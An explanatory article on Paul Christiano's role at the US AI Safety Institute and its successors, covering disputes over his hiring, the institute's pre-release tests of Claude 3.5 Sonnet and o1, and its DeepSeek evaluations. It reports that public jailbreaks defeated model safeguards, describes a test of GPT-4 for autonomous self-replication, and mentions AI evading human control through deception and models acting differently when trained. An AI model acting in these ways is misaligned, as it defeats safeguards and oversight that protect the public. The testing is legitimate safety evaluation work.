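# Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

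## The April 2024 appointment and the reported staff objections

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, appointed him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His job was to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for abilities that could threaten national security. Christiano had a long technical record and was more widely known for giving high estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A month before the announcement, a news site had reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the choice. The AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Christiano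 still advises it.

NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It lists among its core competencies measurement science, the development of standards and "rigorous traceability", which means that anyone can trace a measurement step by step to an agreed reference. It also writes cybersecurity guidelines, and in January 2023 it released a framework for handling the risks of AI. Late that year President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties with short deadlines. The department set up the AISI within NIST in November 2023 to help carry them out. Some of the duties concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, including the risk that an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

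The institute started with little money. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it. The institute's British counterpart expected to spend more than £100 million in its first two years.

Raimondo named five people to the institute's leadership on 16 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce described their roles in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Adam Russell, a social anthropologist who had run programmes at two government research agencies, became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell, a Commerce official, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Rob Reich,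 a political scientist on leave from Stanford, took charge of relations with civil society groups, and Mark Latonero came from the White House science office to handle international work. The institute already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. Christiano was the only one of the five newcomers whose stated duties included testing models, so his opinions about which dangers to test for mattered more than his colleagues' did.

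### Christiano's route to the post

Christiano has a degree in mathematics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The best-known result of those years is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs from a model and mark the better one, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict what people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly, which lets them train towards aims nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. Christiano led the research for an early paper on the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, and the Commerce Department called RLHF a foundational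 safety technique in its announcement.

In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment. ARC soon also began running model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, on other organisations' models. According to an April 2024 Ars Technica article, ARC helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 for "autonomous replication", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep going without human help, and found the model "ineffective" at it.

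The evaluations project, ARC Evals, later became the independent group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The Commerce Department credited Christiano with launching the project. A Wikipedia article mirrored by PrivacyTools gives the larger role to Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI alignment researcher, who formed ARC Evals in 2022 and became METR's chief executive; the project split from ARC in December 2023. The two accounts are compatible, since Christiano ran the organisation in which Barnes built the testing group. Christiano was also a METR board member and technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with the group, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

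So by early 2024 Christiano had done a small private version of the work the government wanted. Taking the post meant giving up the leadership of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Jacob Hilton, a mathematician by training who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, was executive director while Christiano was in government, according to his profile at the research training programme MATS (*Jacob Hilton*). ARC's staff page gives no date for the handover, but it now lists Christiano as executive director, president and one of three board members. Christiano returned in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

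Christiano also had a formal role at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models a government tester would want to examine. In 2023 the company set up a trust run by five people with no financial stake in it, who could elect and remove some of its directors and would eventually be able to do so for a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced Christiano as one of the first five trustees. If he had stayed, he would have been testing the company's products as a federal official while helping to choose its directors. He resigned from the trust before starting the government job, as he told TIME by email. TIME described that job as leading the AISI, which overstated his role because Kelly was the director.

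### VentureBeat's report of March 2024

VentureBeat reported that NIST was "facing an internal crisis" over Christiano's expected appointment. Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign, according to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" who asked for anonymity. One source said that the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known of it until that day. VentureBeat wrote that the choice "was said to come directly" from Raimondo, but did not specify who had said so. Employees reportedly objected because they saw Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism, two related schools of thought, as a threat to the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

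Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It grew out of effective altruism, and the philosopher William MacAskill popularized it. Many people who hold these views have concluded that an AI catastrophe is among the worst things that could happen to future generations, and they have put money and careers into preventing one. By 2024 effective altruism had a bad reputation in parts of Washington and the press. Its most famous donor had been Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had since been convicted. VentureBeat reported a common criticism that the movement had become a "cult-like group" of rich and influential people.

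VentureBeat did not specify Christiano's ties to effective altruism, but he had written about AI policy on an effective altruism forum. Zach Robinson, one of his fellow trustees at Anthropic, was also interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that houses effective altruist projects. Such connections are common in alignment research, which the movement has done much to fund and staff, and they do not by themselves show how a person would design a test.

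NIST had faced similar suspicion before. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the agency to complain about a lack of transparency around the AISI, especially its failure to announce a competitive process for planned research grants. The complaint centred on a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that VentureBeat described as having ties to effective altruism and the AI industry. Like Christiano, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been one of Anthropic's first five trustees. People already worried that a small circle was gaining influence over the institute could see Christiano's appointment, and especially the reported haste and secrecy of his hiring, as another example of it.

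The appointment that VentureBeat reported went ahead, so its sources did know something that the public did not. Official statements only partly address the claim about Raimondo. The Commerce Department announced that she had named Christiano, but the same sentence covered the other four appointees, and such press releases credit the Secretary whoever made the choice. Who chose him was a sensitive matter because VentureBeat described the post as "non-political", meaning that a president's team does not fill it with its own people. The claim of a rushed process rests on a single anonymous source. More than a month passed between the report and the announcement, but that does not show whether the hiring had been rushed before then.

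Nobody has confirmed the threats to resign. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had not heard back from any of them when it published. Ars Technica could not confirm the threats after the announcement either, since the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Its reporter looked for public statements by NIST employees who might be considering leaving and found none. No resignation over the appointment has become public since. This is only moderate evidence against a staff revolt, because scientists can leave quietly without giving a reason, and people sometimes make a sincere threat and then change their minds.

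Readers who discussed the article online when it came out found other weak points. Several noticed that VentureBeat had not described its sources as NIST employees. One argued that VentureBeat would surely have said so if they were, because it would have made the story stronger. Another answered that a source inside a small agency might not want even that published, for fear that managers would trace the leak. Readers also asked how many people had threatened to resign. The two sources could have been describing dozens of colleagues or speaking mainly for themselves. One reader put the chance that the story was broadly correct at more than half, because a threat to resign is a concrete allegation, but conceded that the story would be misleading if only one or two people had made the threat. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Some discontent among NIST staff is likely, but its extent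 is unknown.

Later coverage was less careful. Within about a week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the threats as "a mutiny brewing" at NIST. VentureBeat had linked the objection to Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism, but Ars Technica, summarising the same report, wrote that staff objected "seemingly" because of his views on AI doom. These are separate concerns, and a person could have either one without the other. When the appointment became official, SiliconANGLE's headline on *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) singled out one of the five as an "AI 'doomer'", and the story opened with a 50 percent chance of doom that Christiano had once given on a podcast. Little of the coverage made clear that this figure covered more than human extinction.

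### The dispute over NIST's mission

The dispute over the appointment reflected a disagreement about what a measurement agency should measure. Critics of the focus on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future, argued that it drew attention away from harms that already existed and could be measured, such as bias, misinformation, invasions of privacy and ordinary cybersecurity failures. With up to $10 million for its new institute, the agency could not study everything and had to choose what to test first.

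Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, was one of two critics who spoke under their own names. She told Ars Technica that Biden's order had absorbed "weird AI doomer discourse" and so instructed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". She saw this as the underlying problem and the appointment as a consequence, though she thought NIST probably could have chosen differently. In her view, the whole story of AI safety "takes people out of the picture", when the concern should be what people do with technology, not what technology does on its own.

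Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google fired her from its AI ethics team, mocked Christiano on X for publishing on "a cult forum" and pulling "random numbers" out of nowhere. Her criticism of the numbers would matter to a measurement scientist, because NIST's authority depends on readings that others can check. Other laboratories can try to reproduce a test of whether a model can give useful help with a weapon, but they can't check a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that way. Christiano, however, had presented his numbers as rough personal guesses and not as the output of a calibrated model, and the AISI had not hired him to produce more of them.

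The fullest defence came from Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He pointed out that the executive order specifically directed NIST and the AISI to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for those tasks. On the alleged haste, he wrote on X that if the institute could hire someone quickly, that was something to celebrate, because the order's "aggressive timelines" required it.

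In the online discussion of VentureBeat's report, a reader asked whether Christiano was really an expert in such weapons. Nothing in the career that the Commerce Department described suggests that he was. He did know how to find out what an AI model can do, and a testing programme needs that skill as well as knowledge of how pathogens spread. Kaushik's phrase is best read as a judgement about Christiano's ability to test models.

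Kaushik told VentureBeat that he understood why NIST scientists would be apprehensive. NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he said, and a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was new to it. He thought the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for ensuring that any appointment fit the agency's mission and methods, and he hoped the AISI would rely on NIST's strengths without trying to remake the agency. He cautioned that the threats to quit would be serious if they were real, and said that if the choice of one person drove out the agency's "superstar scientists", Raimondo should weigh what she would lose and reconsider.

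Bender and Kaushik both reasoned from the executive order, but they disagreed about whether its agenda was sound. If it was unsound, anyone who did the job as Biden's order framed it would have been doing the wrong work, and Christiano's opinions hardly matter. If it was sound, the question is whether Christiano could do the work well, and the critics offered little to counter a record that included RLHF and an early programme of outside testing. Bender's standard, which concerns what people do with technology, also covers more of the agenda than the talk of fantasy scenarios suggests, including the risk that someone uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent. Her objection is strongest against tests of what a model might do by itself, such as the replication test that ARC ran on GPT-4.

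Christiano's published views on policy were milder than the label "doomer" implies. In October 2023 he argued for responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards as its models grow more capable, and to a pause if it cannot put them in place in time. He thought good policies could reduce the risk dramatically but not remove it. He did not think a pause was necessary yet, and he considered it defensible for companies to keep developing AI if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk. Such a plan depends on tests that work. Christiano replied to people who worried that the tests might themselves cause an accident that the world faced a much larger risk "from underestimating model capabilities and walking into danger".

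## The mandate to test frontier models and the tests that followed

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave Christiano three duties when it announced his appointment. He was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", chiefly for capabilities of national security concern. He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and on risk mitigations to make frontier models safer and more secure. His NIST staff profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), has the same wording.

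The post came with little formal power. Christiano worked under the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the institute was not a regulator. It could not order a company to hand over a model, so it needed the developer's consent to test one before release. It also could not stop a company from releasing a model, whatever the tests showed.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the AISI announced a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and the institute would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to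 the companies.

The announcement mentioned no promise by either company to act on the suggestions or to delay a release. TechRepublic, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the UK institute had already run a pre-deployment test on the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year.

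### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The AISI and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared their first findings with Anthropic before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. Four weeks after the release, they published a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model's scores are now out of date, but the technical report records in detail how the institute worked.

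The institutes tested the model in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards against misuse. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first did trial runs on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults that might have held the model back, and corrected the prompts and software before running the full tests. They wanted to know what the model could do for someone who had learned to use it well.

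In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed a next step, such as running a command. The software carried out that step on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached the limit on steps.

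The institutes compared the results with those of models already on the market: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, OpenAI's o1-preview. If a new model is no better at hacking than one the public has used for months, its release probably adds little danger. The testers had tuned their agents for the two versions of Sonnet, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They accepted this because it made them less likely to miss an increase in dangerous ability.

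| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK institute | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | AISI | 57% | 48% |
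| Software engineering | UK institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 47% | 35% |

The AISI took its hacking challenges from professional competitions in which teams break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of characters. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. The gap between 32.5 and 35 percent is a single challenge, 13 solved against 14. None of the four models solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. Sonnet's lead on the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of professional experience, was also a single task. The UK testers then gave the model hints on some tasks it had failed. In one network attack, it found every device and made a correct plan but could not carry it out even with help.

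In biology, the AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that experts with doctorates had also answered. Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts at planning molecular cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but matched them at reading tables. When given specialised software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, which shows how much a result can depend on the tools that testers provide. The questions did not cover biological weapons directly, and the institute wrote that studies of people doing real laboratory work with AI help would be a better guide to the danger. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

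The safeguards did badly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When the AISI made harmful requests directly, 98 percent of the model's answers were unhelpful. The testers then tried four jailbreaks, most of them public or adapted from public ones. With each, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. Another language model scored the answers. On 50 answers that staff had marked by hand, it gave the same score on 32 and came within one point on 47. The UK institute reused a jailbreak it had written for the older Sonnet. With it, the new model complied with 78 percent of the requests in one public set of harmful requests at the first attempt and 98 percent within five.

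Under a licensing system, a result like that might have delayed the release, but the institutes could only report their findings to Anthropic. They noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public AI systems, and they warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had limited time and spent much less on running the model than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks, so a determined user with more money might get more out of it. The results could also overstate the model's ability, because it may have seen public test questions during training. The UK institute found slightly lower scores on its private hacking tasks, but it had too few tasks to tell whether this was the reason.

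### The test of o1

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way before the company released it on 5 December 2024, but this time they covered three areas and left out safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the AISI with its hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. This partly answers the doubt about whether Christiano knew enough about weapons, since the institute could borrow expertise its staff lacked.

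The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Even so, o1 solved 45 percent of the AISI's hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. On the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, it scored 36 percent, while the best comparison model scored 46 percent.

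On the AISI's machine learning tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent in the first report. In the o1 report a month later, the best comparison model scored 49 percent, even though the comparison group included the upgraded Sonnet. Chance or a change in the tasks or software could explain the difference, so readers cannot safely compare scores across the two reports.

### The draft guidance on misuse

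Christiano's other two duties concerned guidance, and the AISI's main guidance publication was NIST AI 800-1. The institute released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public safety. Biden's executive order gave three examples of such dangers: helping people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Sonnet and o1 tests covered abilities related to the first two but did not directly test the third, which is the closest to Christiano's own field.

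The draft recommended that before training a model, developers list who might misuse it and how, estimate its abilities from those of similar models, and decide what level of risk they would consider unacceptable. If they could not adequately protect a dangerous model from theft, they should adjust or halt its development. Before release, they should test its abilities and have independent experts attack its safeguards, then release it only if the remaining risk was within their limit. Afterwards, they should watch for misuse, promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and publish regular reports.

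This plan resembles the responsible scaling policies that Christiano defended in 2023. The resemblance is weak evidence that he shaped the draft, because several leading AI companies had already adopted similar policies by then.

After comments from more than 70 experts, the institute issued a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The institute now called the guidelines "voluntary" in the opening sentence. It dropped the separate step of setting an unacceptable level of risk and asked developers to match their safeguards to the abilities they expected, taking costs and benefits into account. It put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed new appendices on chemical and biological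 misuse and on cyberattacks, and invited comments until 15 March 2025.

Both drafts dealt with deliberate misuse of AI. The first explicitly excluded bias and false output, two of the everyday problems that the institute's critics wanted NIST to study. The second explicitly excluded accidental harm to public safety.

### The later evaluations of DeepSeek

After its renaming as CAISI, the institute began publishing evaluations of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, made by the company DeepSeek, mainly to find out how far the model lagged behind the best American ones. CAISI needed no access agreement because anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It ran the model on rented computers.

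NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives results from nine sets of tasks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

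p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models, giving each of the five areas equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. By this estimate, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about twelve times DeepSeek V4's.

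CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models that were about two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Private tests are harder to game because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The eight-month figure is still approximate. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking result from a sample of a single set of challenges.

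In September 2025, CAISI had already evaluated three DeepSeek models on more than ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and tracked downloads and prices. Howard Lutnick, by then Secretary of Commerce, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI found in 2025 that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven sets of tasks.

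These evaluations served trade and foreign policy as well as safety. CAISI also continued to work with American developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a joint effort with the UK institute to find security flaws in the two companies' systems. Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made.

### Christiano's own part in the testing

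The official publications credit this work to institutions. The Sonnet report names the two institutes but no individual testers. The title pages of both drafts of the misuse guidance name the AISI, the Secretary of Commerce and the head of NIST. Christiano's name appears in the appointment announcement and in his staff profile, but both date from April 2024 and describe what he "will" do, so they are good evidence of why the department hired him but not of what he did there.

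Christiano was very probably involved in the 2024 tests, because they closely match his first duty. The published record does not show whether he chose the areas to test, designed any of the tasks or wrote any of the text. It also does not show whether he, as a former Anthropic trustee, recused himself from the test of the company's model.

The Sonnet test has one documented link to Christiano's earlier career, through the UK institute's part of the testing. US AISI and UK AISI state that UK AISI adapted just over half of its groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR, the successor to Christiano's evaluations project. Most of UK AISI's estimates of how long the tasks take a human expert also came from METR.

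## The renaming of the institute and Christiano's later roles

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had set most of the AISI's tasks, but the institute stayed open because it belonged to the Commerce Department and the revocation did not abolish it. Elizabeth Kelly left as director in early February. The institute was not part of an AI summit in Paris that month, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). News outlets reported in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Such cuts threatened the institute more than the rest of NIST. It was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires with weak job protection.

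By late May the administration had decided to keep the institute under another name. Two people told Axios that it would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of a press release in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced a new name that omitted the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

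Lutnick did not object to testing itself. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that at an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it". His complaint in June, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), was about "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The new policy changed little in law, since the AISI had never been a regulator and had always relied on companies to volunteer their models.

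### The new remit

A slide by NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In 2026 the body took a third name, which is also the title of NIST's current description of its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The duties have barely changed. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

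The renamed institute therefore kept the testing in Christiano's first duty. Its new remit's list of risks omits the third danger in Biden's order, a model that evades human control through deception, though the words "such as" leave room for other risks in American models. The remit mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in systems made by adversaries.

Foreign AI gained the most emphasis. The 2024 description of Christiano's job did not distinguish between American and foreign models, but CAISI has to assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It also looks for backdoors, hidden ways into a system that its maker could use later. The DeepSeek evaluations are part of this work. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In November 2024 the Commerce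 and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and the network has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

The emphasis had moved further by March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The list did not mention testing American models for dangerous abilities, though such tests could fit under secure deployment.

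The testing may have survived because it had concerned national security from the start, though no official has given that as the reason. The administration associated its predecessor's AI policy with censorship, and would probably have had less use for an institute that had spent its first year on bias and misinformation. It had no such reason to object to testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead attributed the survival of the core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The two explanations are compatible, because the focus on national security may have won the institute that support. If the focus did save the work, most of the credit belongs to Biden's order, which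 named the weapons risks almost six months before Christiano arrived.

### Changes of director in 2026

The centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns took the post in April and lost it four days later over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Chris Fall replaced him late that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, and the department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks. It still had not found one on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre's troubles in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White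 House* (2026).

Christiano had once been an Anthropic trustee, but he kept a post at the centre under both presidents. The two cases may have turned out differently because Christiano had left the trust before he entered government and was never the director.

The White House meanwhile took a closer interest in the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to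 report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needed the money, since its $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by the time of the October report and follows a wider change in vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Researchers normally use the term for AI far more capable than any human,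 but in the centre's remit it refers to the same commercial systems as before.

ABC News also carried the claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. That is too sweeping for the whole year, since NIST's publications list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that China's Z.ai released in mid-August. The list also includes two documents under the CAISSI name: a guide to handling incidents during model training and testing, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", the amount by which AI improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so it may have come out after the Associated Press story. Its subject is close to that of the guidance called for in Christiano's 2024 job description, but the list does not connect him with the draft.

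### From head of AI safety to adviser

Christiano writes on his website that he was technical lead at both the AISI and CAISI, and that he is now a technical adviser at CAISI. He therefore still had a leading role after the institute was renamed in June 2025. It is unclear whether "technical lead" was a new post or another name for head of AI safety. His NIST staff profile does not show when his title changed, because NIST last updated it on 29 April 2024, when he was new to the job.

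By June 2026, a mentor page at MATS, the research training programme, listed Christiano as a technical adviser and described his leadership of ARC as in the past. So he gave up the lead role at the institute within about a year of the renaming, apparently before he returned to ARC. A later MATS page lists the advisory role alongside his renewed post as ARC's executive director.

When Christiano returned to ARC, he said he was spending one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a category for people the government hires for a limited number of days. He planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research, which tries to explain, step by step, how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Such an explanation could let researchers predict what a model will do in situations its training did not cover, including whether it tells the truth only when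 it believes it is being trained. Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI made human researchers obsolete. He thought those odds justified passing up other work, though he said he might do more work for governments again later.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation wrote that Christiano "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at the centre, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* put the role in the past tense. The foundation's notice deserves more weight because it also set out how he would act as an adviser from then on, which would make no sense if he had left. The notice is the latest dated evidence that he held the job. No departure has been announced since, and the reports about officials moving to the White House did not name them.

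### The seat on the OpenAI Foundation board

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops the models, but it can appoint and replace all the company's directors. The foundation says Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios reported that he was joining both boards. Nine people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards at the time. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, already had the same arrangement as Christiano.

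Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano also joined. The committee oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can order safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to this authority.

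As a committee member, Christiano has a say in whether a model is released, though only at OpenAI. He had no comparable power in government. The AISI could publish its finding that jailbreaks defeated the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could not have stopped the model's release.

People who discussed the appointment online doubted how much this would achieve. One argued that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company, before any release. Another warned that OpenAI could ignore its own governance rules. The first objection is valid if the committee uses its authority only at release. The committee could order safety measures earlier, but its explicit power to stop something applies to releases.

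The seat restricted his government work. The foundation promised in a footnote to its announcement that as an adviser Christiano "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from OpenAI matters is unsurprising, because federal law generally bars officials, including part-time ones, from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The promise about evaluations goes further, probably because a bad result for a competitor's model could benefit OpenAI.

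Model evaluations were the core of the job Christiano took in 2024. He can still advise on other subjects, such as how to secure models against theft, as long as OpenAI is not involved. The foundation has not explained whether he can also give guidance on how to conduct evaluations, which was the second of his original duties. Such guidance is not itself a test, but it influences the tests of every company's models.

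### Criticism of the move and Christiano's replies

The usual objection to officials joining companies they have dealt with is that the hope of a future job may make them lenient. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then at an institute that tested OpenAI's o1 model, and then joined the OpenAI foundation's board. Kelly, the AISI's first director, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. The published o1 results show no sign of favour, though readers cannot see what the institute decided not to test. Governments also have few other places to recruit experts, because much of the relevant experience comes from AI companies and the small groups around them. Christiano's case is different because he took the board seat while still a government adviser. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it also keeps him away from the work he knows best.

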